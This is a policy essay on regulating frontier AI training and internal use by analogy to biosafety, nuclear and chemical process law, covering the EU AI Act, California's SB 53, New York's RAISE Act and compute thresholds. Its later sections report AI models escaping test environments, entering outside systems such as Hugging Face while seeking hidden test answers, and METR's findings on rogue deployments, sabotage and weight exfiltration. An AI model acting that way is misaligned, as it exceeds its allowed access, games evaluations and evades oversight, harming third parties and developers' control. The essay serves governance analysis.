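# Laws on hazardous research and production as a model for rules on AI training and internal use

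## Regulating an activity instead of its product

Most safety law deals with products. Regulators check a car, a toy or a medicine before the public can buy it, and courts handle cases of harm that those checks fail to prevent. Other laws regulate a hazardous activity itself, however its results are later used. Under this approach, called process regulation, a laboratory that grows a lethal virus or a company that builds a nuclear reactor must meet safety conditions from the start, even if it never sells anything. Researchers and lawmakers now ask whether similar rules should apply to the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI), because those companies use their newest systems internally before the public sees them.

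An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, the International Center for Law & Economics reserves "system" for the broader product around a model, with its interface, data connections and guardrails. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that five to ten American firms produce them. Copying a trained model costs little by comparison, and whoever copies the weights has the model.

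A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Legal texts use other terms for much the same thing. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists "dual-use foundation model" in a 2023 US executive order, "covered model" in a California bill and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act.

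Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before or without public release. Much of the literature calls this "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines that term as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. A model can be in internal use long before its release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April, and even then gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

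### One flask and one model under three kinds of rule

A laboratory might keep ebolavirus for research and never let it leave the building. Similarly, a company might train a frontier model, never release it, and use it to write code and run experiments for the next model.

Use-based regulation governs particular applications of a technology, such as AI in hiring or medicine. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz defends it as the historical norm. He writes that no single law governs how people build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. Rules of this type barely cover a virus still in a laboratory flask, because there is not yet a use to regulate. Vaccine law applies once somebody tests or sells a vaccine, and criminal law applies once somebody releases the virus on purpose.

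A use-based rule can reach an unreleased model if the company itself puts the model to a regulated use. HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. A developer that used its unreleased model to sort job applicants would plausibly have fallen under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that a use-based rule could reach a developer that has its model trade on financial markets. But nobody lists writing code for a successor model as a sensitive application. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a model's dangerous tendencies, such as a readiness to deceive, arise in training, before the model is used, and that users can seldom detect them.

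Model-level rules are duties that apply to an AI model itself, from training onwards, whatever it is used for. The best-known attempt is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required a safety plan for models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. An unreleased model could fall under such a rule, because the amount of computation used to train it is the same whether or not anyone can buy it.

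*Registration and related security risk assessments*, a US rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), prohibits anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed biological agent or toxin without a certificate of registration, apart from stated exemptions. The rule applies regardless of the purpose of the work.

The requirements for that certificate regulate the laboratory's process. Stix and colleagues list them: a security plan covering the building, the inventory and the computers; a biosafety plan; a plan for incidents; and a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. These mostly concern locks, staff and procedures rather than the virus itself. So one law can name an object as its trigger and impose duties that govern an activity. US rules also govern research on other products. Stix and colleagues found that a US manufacturer needs a permit to run pre-market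 tests of a new pesticide, and must assess the health risks of a new chemical before exposing its own research staff to it.

Process rules for an unreleased model would likewise cover who can access the weights, what the model may do on the company's computers, and who monitors it. Rules about the model alone can miss much of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models. No property of any model at the company would have revealed the problem. They conclude that the law should regulate large developers as companies, which addresses whom the rules should cover but leaves open what those companies must do.

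### Harm before sale

One reason to regulate an activity itself is that it can harm people who never buy its product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates product accidents, such as a plane crash caused by a manufacturing defect, whose victims are customers, from non-product accidents, such as a reactor meltdown, whose victims are third parties. Trout's AI example of a non-product accident is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The company has not yet sold anything at that point, so rules that apply only from the point of sale would not cover the accident.

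Customers have some protection even without regulators. They can compare safety ratings, pay more for a safer product or buy from another firm, and a firm with a bad reputation loses business. Economists disagree about how well this works, and Trout's review of their models finds mixed results, but it does give firms a reason to take care. People who live downwind of a laboratory can't apply this pressure because they have no contract with it and buy nothing from it, and most won't know what it stores. The same problem arises when an AI company uses a system internally. Stix and colleagues argue that the company then has less incentive to make the system safe and reliable than if it had to sell it.

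The remaining option is for courts to make companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that had to pay the full amount would have reason to prevent that harm, whoever the victims were. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this incentive weakens when a company's assets are smaller than the harm it could do, because the company can never pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected bill is only $10 million. It would turn down a safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year, even though society would gain from it.

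Whether AI companies could pay for an accident depends on its size. Trout considered a bill of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm. Based on mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising money if investors stayed calm. The leading developers have grown a great deal since then, so a bill of that size is now less of a problem. Trout had expected inability to pay to be the main distortion of companies' incentives, but came to doubt this. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, and puts more weight on the race for market share and founders' overconfidence.

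*Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in the magazine Noema, favours liability and argues that courts should treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. But it concedes that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance, and that a bad enough catastrophe might leave no working court to sue in.

Compulsory insurance could partly solve this problem. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a scheme modelled on nuclear liability law, in which the developer alone is liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap well above what it could pay by itself, and must carry insurance. Through its premiums, the developer would pay for some of the risk in advance. But the problem remains for losses beyond what insurers will cover, and compensation paid afterwards doesn't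 help people who were killed.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Inability to pay and escape from suit favour rules in advance. For AI, knowledge may well favour liability, since developers understand their models better than any agency does, and a regulator that knows little can impose expensive rules that prevent nothing. *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) objects on grounds of fairness, asking why anyone would regulate AI that way. But the law restricts people who hold a flask of ebolavirus even if they have hurt nobody, because one lapse could kill people who had no say. The disagreement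 therefore depends on whether an unreleased frontier model is dangerous in the same way as the flask.

### METR's three routes to harm before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, criticised the field's habit of testing a model shortly before release and treating it as harmless until then. METR's own earlier work had done the same. Crash tests and clinical trials also follow this pattern, and METR accepts it where the main danger is to the consumer. But it described three ways that powerful AI could harm outsiders before release.

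The first risk is that somebody steals the weights and uses the model without safeguards. Testing before release does little to prevent this, and METR notes in a footnote that training is harder to undo than use. A company can switch off a public service or stop its staff from using a model, but somebody can steal the weights as long as they exist. That risk continues after release, and Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is any easier to steal than a public one. The argument therefore supports strong security from the moment training produces a model worth stealing, without a special rule for the months before launch.

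Employees could also misuse the model. Internal versions often lack the safety training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers keep for research and which comply with any request. A test done after staff have started using such a model comes too late to stop them from misusing it.

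The last route needs no human wrongdoer, because a model may pursue goals that its developers did not intend. When it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, it could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. METR thought this could happen even during training. In 2025 the evidence came mostly from experiments. By mid-2026 METR had studied the agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not the ability to hide a large one from an active investigation. In July 2026 agents got out of their test environments.

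METR still wants tests before release, but it also asks for earlier tests and forecasts of what a model will be able to do, security and monitoring inside the company, and disclosure of how the company manages the risk. It notes that society requires strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before anyone deploys the results, and says that developers of AI able to automate AI research or help build biological weapons should face the same requirement. METR makes this comparison in one sentence and does not say which of the many rules in those two fields it has in mind, or whether they would work for an AI model, which is stored as a file of numbers.

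### Three precedents and a test

Biosafety containment is the set of rules for handling dangerous organisms in laboratories. The rules define four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4), each with its own practices, equipment and building features. The level required depends on both the organism and what the scientists do with it.

A company needs a licence before it can legally build and run a nuclear reactor. In the United States, the regulator's inspectors also work at the plant, with real-time access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper contrast this with how little governments can see of how AI companies use their systems internally.

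Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. The disputed kind makes the agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread. In gain-of-function review, reviewers examine a proposed experiment of that kind before it starts and can ask for changes or advise against it.

Chemical process safety rules, which cover plants that handle large amounts of hazardous substances, are a useful supporting case because these plants change their equipment and methods more often than reactors do.

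Rules from one field may not work in another, even when the dangers are similar. Each feature of these laws needs its own examination to establish what it does, what conditions it depends on, and whether those conditions hold for AI. For example, a locked freezer keeps a virus away from people without permission. It works because the virus is a physical thing that a thief must carry out of the room, leaving a gap on the shelf. Model weights need the same protection but do not meet this condition, because a thief can copy them over a network and leave the original in place, with nothing missing at the next stocktake.

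## What AI law now says about training and internal use

The EU, California and New York already have laws on frontier models, and each applies to some extent before a model is released. That extent became a practical question in summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is still working out what it can do about such incidents under the EU's law.

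### When the EU's AI Act begins to apply

The AI Act imposes duties on "providers", roughly the companies that develop AI and supply it under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, providers of general-purpose models must document certain information unless they qualify for an open-source exemption. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk above a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

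Parts of Article 55 look like process regulation. It covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, and its duty to secure the hardware makes sense from the first day of training. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the market. A provider does this when it first supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A developer that keeps a model to itself has not obviously supplied it to anyone. The Act's second trigger, "putting into service", includes a company's own use, but its definition mentions only AI systems, not models.

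Two exclusions narrow the Act further. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that trains a model, tests it for a month and then has it write code for its successor could try to rely on Article 2(8) for the tests and on Article 2(6) for the coding.

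Apollo Research, which also published Stix and colleagues' report, argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act covers most internal use, though it calls the question open. Before staff can do much with a model, the company has to build it into a system with tools and permissions. If they then use that system in the EU, the company has put it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market, so the duties on models apply. On this reading, the company loses the protection of Article 2(8) on the day internal use starts.

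Apollo Research also reads Article 2(6) narrowly, because of the word "sole". The Act does not define scientific research, so Apollo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates laboratory-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product. Under this reading, a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies would be exempt, but one that helps to build the company's next commercial model would not. The Commission could still choose a wider definition. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that companies could avoid the Act by structuring commercial work as research.

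Recital 97 supports both sides. It exempts a provider's own model from the duties on models when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This helps Apollo Research's case specifically for frontier models, although recitals guide interpretation and cannot create a duty by themselves.

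The Act's geographic scope is a harder problem for the argument. Each of the four ways Apollo Research says the Act could apply requires some link to the EU, such as staff there who use the system or receive its output from abroad. An American company that let only its San Francisco staff use a model, and kept the output there, would probably stay outside the Act until it sold something in Europe.

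The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The duties have a real effect on a model that later goes on sale in Europe, because the provider must be able to show that it managed the risks during training. They have much less effect on a model that never goes on sale, since the provider may never have to show anything.

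### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The Code covers more of the period before release than the Act's text does. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, and must have a Safety and Security Framework in place before the model goes on the market. They also promise lighter evaluations along the way, when the computation used for training, the computation the model uses to answer, or the model's "affordances" (its tools and permissions) change. They must report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

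Signatories describe a model's abilities and give its evaluation results in a Model Report, which the Code requires only when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper found that if a model stays inside the company, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) mainly receives reports of any serious incidents and the framework, a high-level description of the company's processes.

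Signatories also define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. A company could therefore classify its internal environment as low-risk, exempt a model there from the stricter safeguards, and still comply with the Code.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the office can get access to models, run its own evaluations, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

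Some of these powers suit unreleased models better than others. A recall achieves nothing if the model was never on the market. The AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that even when a model has been released, its provider can respond to a recall by saying it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Pandit would like regulators to specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. That would be a rule about the process, and it would work equally well before release.

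The EU's power to ask questions may be its most useful. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that providers can be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even without another violation. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, so being based in the United States does not protect them. Before August the EU had to rely more on persuasion. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic agreed to share the model only in June 2026, months after its own staff had started using it.

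### Internal use in American law

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, explicitly mentions internal use. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", the bigger companies that train frontier models. Each must publish a framework on its website that describes, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

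The state also receives information that the public doesn't see. Every quarter, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and say whether they involved internal use. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the developer doesn't have to publish its more detailed report on a new model until release.

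New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions on internal use. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws in January 2026 and found a few differences.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
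| Registration of developers | None | Disclosure statement to an office in the Department of Financial Services, renewed every two years |
| Protection for employees who report concerns | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | No equivalent provision |
| Limit on territory | None identified | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

New York's registration rule is the closest thing in either law to a biosafety rule, because a developer must identify itself in a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. But a laboratory must also satisfy the authorities about its security and staff to get its registration certificate, whereas no official decides whether a developer's containment is good enough for the model it is about to train.

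Kwon and Casper also examined the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. (This is separate from the Great American AI Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.) The bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company with a model above 10^26 FLOP that it used only to automate its own research would arguably have to comply. But the bill enforces this duty by banning companies that don't comply from deploying their models, and it defines deployment as letting a model out of the developer's custody, so the ban would have little effect on a company that didn't plan to release its model.

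### The escapes of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had left a secure test environment, reached the internet and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models were looking for the hidden answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary of the month's events (2026), Anthropic said a setup error had left the models with live internet access, although their instructions described a closed simulation. OpenAI said it was tightening security around its testing infrastructure. Anthropic promised better monitoring of tests and closer oversight of the outside partners that run some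 of them.

In September Google also said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the Commission has also acknowledged an earlier OpenAI incident, in May, in which models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI had not filed the report that the AI Act required. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, has said that Meta and independent testing organisations have had such incidents too. Some of this testing takes place outside the developer's premises, so a rule limited to use inside the company would not cover it.

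The incidents fit the last of METR's three routes to harm before release, and they happened during testing, which METR and others want companies to expand. Testing a model's hacking ability is a little like growing a virus to find out how dangerous it is, in that both give valuable results but need containment.

### The EU inquiry and the research exclusion

By 31 July, two days before the AI Office's powers began, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The office sent its first formal information requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, covering security, external testing and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in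 *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The EU AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the escapes themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of the Euronews story, says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the office found these insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) confirmed in November that the office had asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. A panel of independent scientists had contributed some of the questions.

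Lawyers disagree about whether the Act gives the Commission any power here. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell also thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market and putting them into service, and that using its powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Benifei, who helped to negotiate the text, believes the Commission has the power and that the AI Office mainly lacks staff, expertise and political backing.

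A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. Bot Mutiny says the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The official's reading of the Act is far from biosafety law. A laboratory must contain its virus from the day it acquires it, and an inspector who finds a broken seal can act even if nobody is ill. On the official's reading, a developer with equally poor containment faces no enforcement under the Act until a model gets out and reaches someone in Europe. Enforcement after an escape, like liability, comes too late if the first escape is catastrophic.

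The reading is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own statements. If the duties run from the start of pre-training, a developer can break them during testing, and it is unclear why the Commission would decline to enforce them then. The missing report on the RubyGems incident is easier to explain, because the models had reached an outside service in that case too.

Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on the market, so it should not protect tests on a model already on sale in the EU. The legal experts who spoke to Euronews assumed that the summer's incidents happened before release. If one of the models was already on the EU market at the time, the company would lose its simplest defence for that model.

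Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg story of 4 December, reported that the Commission was considering formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law. Bloomberg's sources suggested that, despite the exemption for research, the incidents could legally count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

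That theory would cover more conduct than the anonymous official's. The breach would be in how the company prepared and supervised its research, and the escape would only be evidence of it. If the Commission adopted the theory and the EU's courts accepted it, a company that skipped the risk assessment could be at fault even if its model did not escape, and the AI Act would start to work as process regulation for developers that sell in Europe. If the courts agreed with Scannell, the EU would need new legislation to regulate developers in this way.

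Gori raised a related problem with the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. This defence makes sense for a company whose goods were stolen from a warehouse, but a laboratory that used it would be admitting a breach, because its entire legal duty is to keep control.

### Three gaps, tested against the summer's events

Kwon and Casper's analysis, published six months before the Hugging Face incident, identifies three gaps in how these laws treat internal use: their scope is unclear, their compliance checks assume a stable product, and regulators lack information. Later events provide strong evidence of the first and third gaps and less direct evidence of the second.

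Kwon and Casper's main concern about scope was that companies would pass off everyday internal use as research. The EU dispute confirms that the boundary is unclear, but even with a clearer one, Article 2(8) would still exempt the tests in which the escapes happened, because they were genuine research. Biosafety law has no such exemption for research, because most of the danger comes from research. An AI law on the same model would have to deliberately cover testing, with rules light enough that companies still do plenty of it.

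The uncertainty in the American laws comes from the word "extensively", which neither California nor New York defines. A developer cannot tell whether it refers to hours of use, the number of systems the model connects to, or how far the company relies on the output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code, and any plausible definition would cover that. A small team's first week with a new model, when the company does not yet know the model well, is much harder to classify. This problem affects the quarterly summaries less, because the duty to send them covers assessments of risk from internal use in general.

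The second gap is that internal systems can change quickly. A company has to keep a model it sells fairly stable for customers, but it can give its internal version new training and tools every week, and split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, but if the company judged each adjustment to be minor, it didn't have to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code ties reassessment to actual changes in the model, which is better in principle. But the duty to update applies only when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined", and the provider makes this judgement itself.

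No public account of the summer's escapes attributes them to a slow accumulation of changes, so this part of the analysis still rests mostly on reasoning. Anthropic's setup error does reveal a related weakness. Live internet access is the kind of new affordance that should prompt a fresh evaluation under the Code, but it did not because nobody at the company had noticed that the model had it. A rule that depends on the developer to report changes cannot catch changes the developer makes by accident, so someone has to check the test environment before and during the test.

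Kwon and Casper's third gap is circular. A regulator often cannot compel information until it has established that the law covers a company or system, but it needs that information to establish coverage. The problem seems smaller than they suggest for identifying companies. So few firms train frontier models that the AI Office easily worked out which ones to question, and New York's register will help identify any newcomers.

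Finding out what those companies run internally is much harder. The Hugging Face breach involved an outside victim, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly. The RubyGems incident also involved an outsider, but OpenAI did not file the required report. If a company stopped an escape at its own firewall, a regulator might see no trace of it. According to Bot Mutiny, the EU's scientific panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI has said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour when it occurs in training or evaluation.

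The existing remedies mostly depend on what the company reports. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates on the company's investigation, but an employee still has to recognise the problem and risk their career by reporting it. The quarterly reports to California and New York contain summaries without the underlying evaluation data or incident logs, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries' accuracy. The EU can demand more detail, but it first has to know about a system that warrants a request.

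## What brings an activity under the rules

A developer in California has to guess whether it is using a model "extensively". Laws on hazardous industries mostly avoid this problem, because whether they apply usually depends on something a company can check before it starts work.

### Names, equipment and quantities

The simplest approach is to list what the rules cover. US law calls certain dangerous organisms and toxins "select agents", and the eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins* lists those that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) considers a potential severe threat to public health. Its 36 entries include ebolavirus, the smallpox virus and ricin. A laboratory can check the list for an organism or toxin to find out whether it needs to register.

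The list also covers genetically modified versions of the agents, and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, because a list of names alone would be easy to evade. HHS can exclude a weakened strain, but the exclusion ends if a scientist restores the strain's virulence.

For some toxins, the main rules apply only above a certain amount. A researcher can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 10,000 milligrams of T-2 toxin without being subject to them. Regulated viruses have no such allowance, presumably because a virus can multiply from a tiny sample. Model weights are similar in that a single copy can be used to make many more.

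Nuclear law defines what it covers by material and equipment. The Atomic Energy Act, as reproduced in GovInfo's *Definitions*, defines "special nuclear material" as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material the regulator adds. A "utilization facility" is equipment that the regulator determines can use such material in quantities that matter for national defence, or in a way that affects public health and safety. In practice this mostly means a reactor. With limited exceptions, even possessing a utilization facility requires a licence, according to ELR's legal summary, *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*. Congress put the rule's purpose in the definition and left the regulator to decide which equipment qualifies.

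Chemical safety laws apply when the amount of a hazardous substance reaches a set threshold. For chlorine, a poisonous gas used to treat water and make plastics, the US Process Safety Management standard, which protects workers, applies to a process with at least 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms). The EU's Seveso III Directive applies to a site with at least 10 tonnes and imposes stricter duties from 25 tonnes. Both laws make it hard to stay below the threshold by dividing up the stock. The US standard treats connected vessels as a single process. The EU directive adds together the fractions of the thresholds reached by substances with similar hazards, so it covers a site with 60% of the threshold amount of one toxic gas and 50% of another.

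The US and EU thresholds for chlorine differ about fifteenfold, so they partly reflect regulators' choices. But a company can measure all these triggers in advance, and the danger behind them hardly changes. A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was fifty years ago, and the amount needed to produce an equally deadly cloud does not fall each year.

Lists of organisms go out of date somewhat faster, because new organisms appear. The select agent list includes the original SARS virus and laboratory-made hybrids of that virus and SARS-CoV-2, but not SARS-CoV-2 itself. HHS reviews the list every two years, as it did in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), and amended that part of the regulations nine times between 2005 and 2024. This pace has been manageable for biology.

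### What a compute threshold measures

The two main training-compute thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, used by the EU, and 10^26, used in California's vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, also used 10^26, and California's SB 53 now uses it to define a frontier model. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

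A developer can calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, applies this method to each stage of training. One stage used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to about 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. The larger Thomson model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, far below the EU's threshold. By the same method, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 14,300 of these chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

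A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it begins, because assembling that many chips takes deliberate planning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this as a strength of compute thresholds and adds that whoever operates or monitors the data centre may be able to verify the figure. The burden is also limited, because the few companies that can carry out frontier training runs do so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). These are large advantages for a rule that has to apply before training, and no other measure of a model has all of them.

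In practice regulators still rely on what AI developers tell them, whereas an inspector at a chemical plant can check a reported quantity by reading the gauge on the tank. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical way to verify reported training compute or to establish that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

The law must also define which computation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to write synthetic training data, repeat part of a run that crashed, or try a technique that did not work. A legislature can answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, so the same model could fall under one state's law and not the other's. The total also depends on how utilisation is estimated. For the larger Thomson model, the estimate based on measured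 utilisation rates was about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% would have given. That made no difference because the model was so far below the threshold, but it could for a model close to it.

### How the threshold decays

Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Three years from now, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then train a model as dangerous as one the law covers today without reaching either threshold.

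The real rate may be higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies that range to the same illustrative capability.

| Yearly fall in training computation needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time until it falls below 10^25 FLOP |
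|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can be used to track a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also arrived at about tenfold by comparing individual models, but the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and its researchers considered the method quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The falling price of using AI models cannot settle the question, because it also reflects cheaper chips and savings in running a model that don't reduce the cost of training it.

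One finding suggests the decay might be slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some improvements save far more computation in large runs than in small ones. In its experiments, as Ho reports them, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from building bigger models, in which case a developer who stays at a fixed scale would gain less. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so they are weak evidence about a legal threshold ten million times higher.

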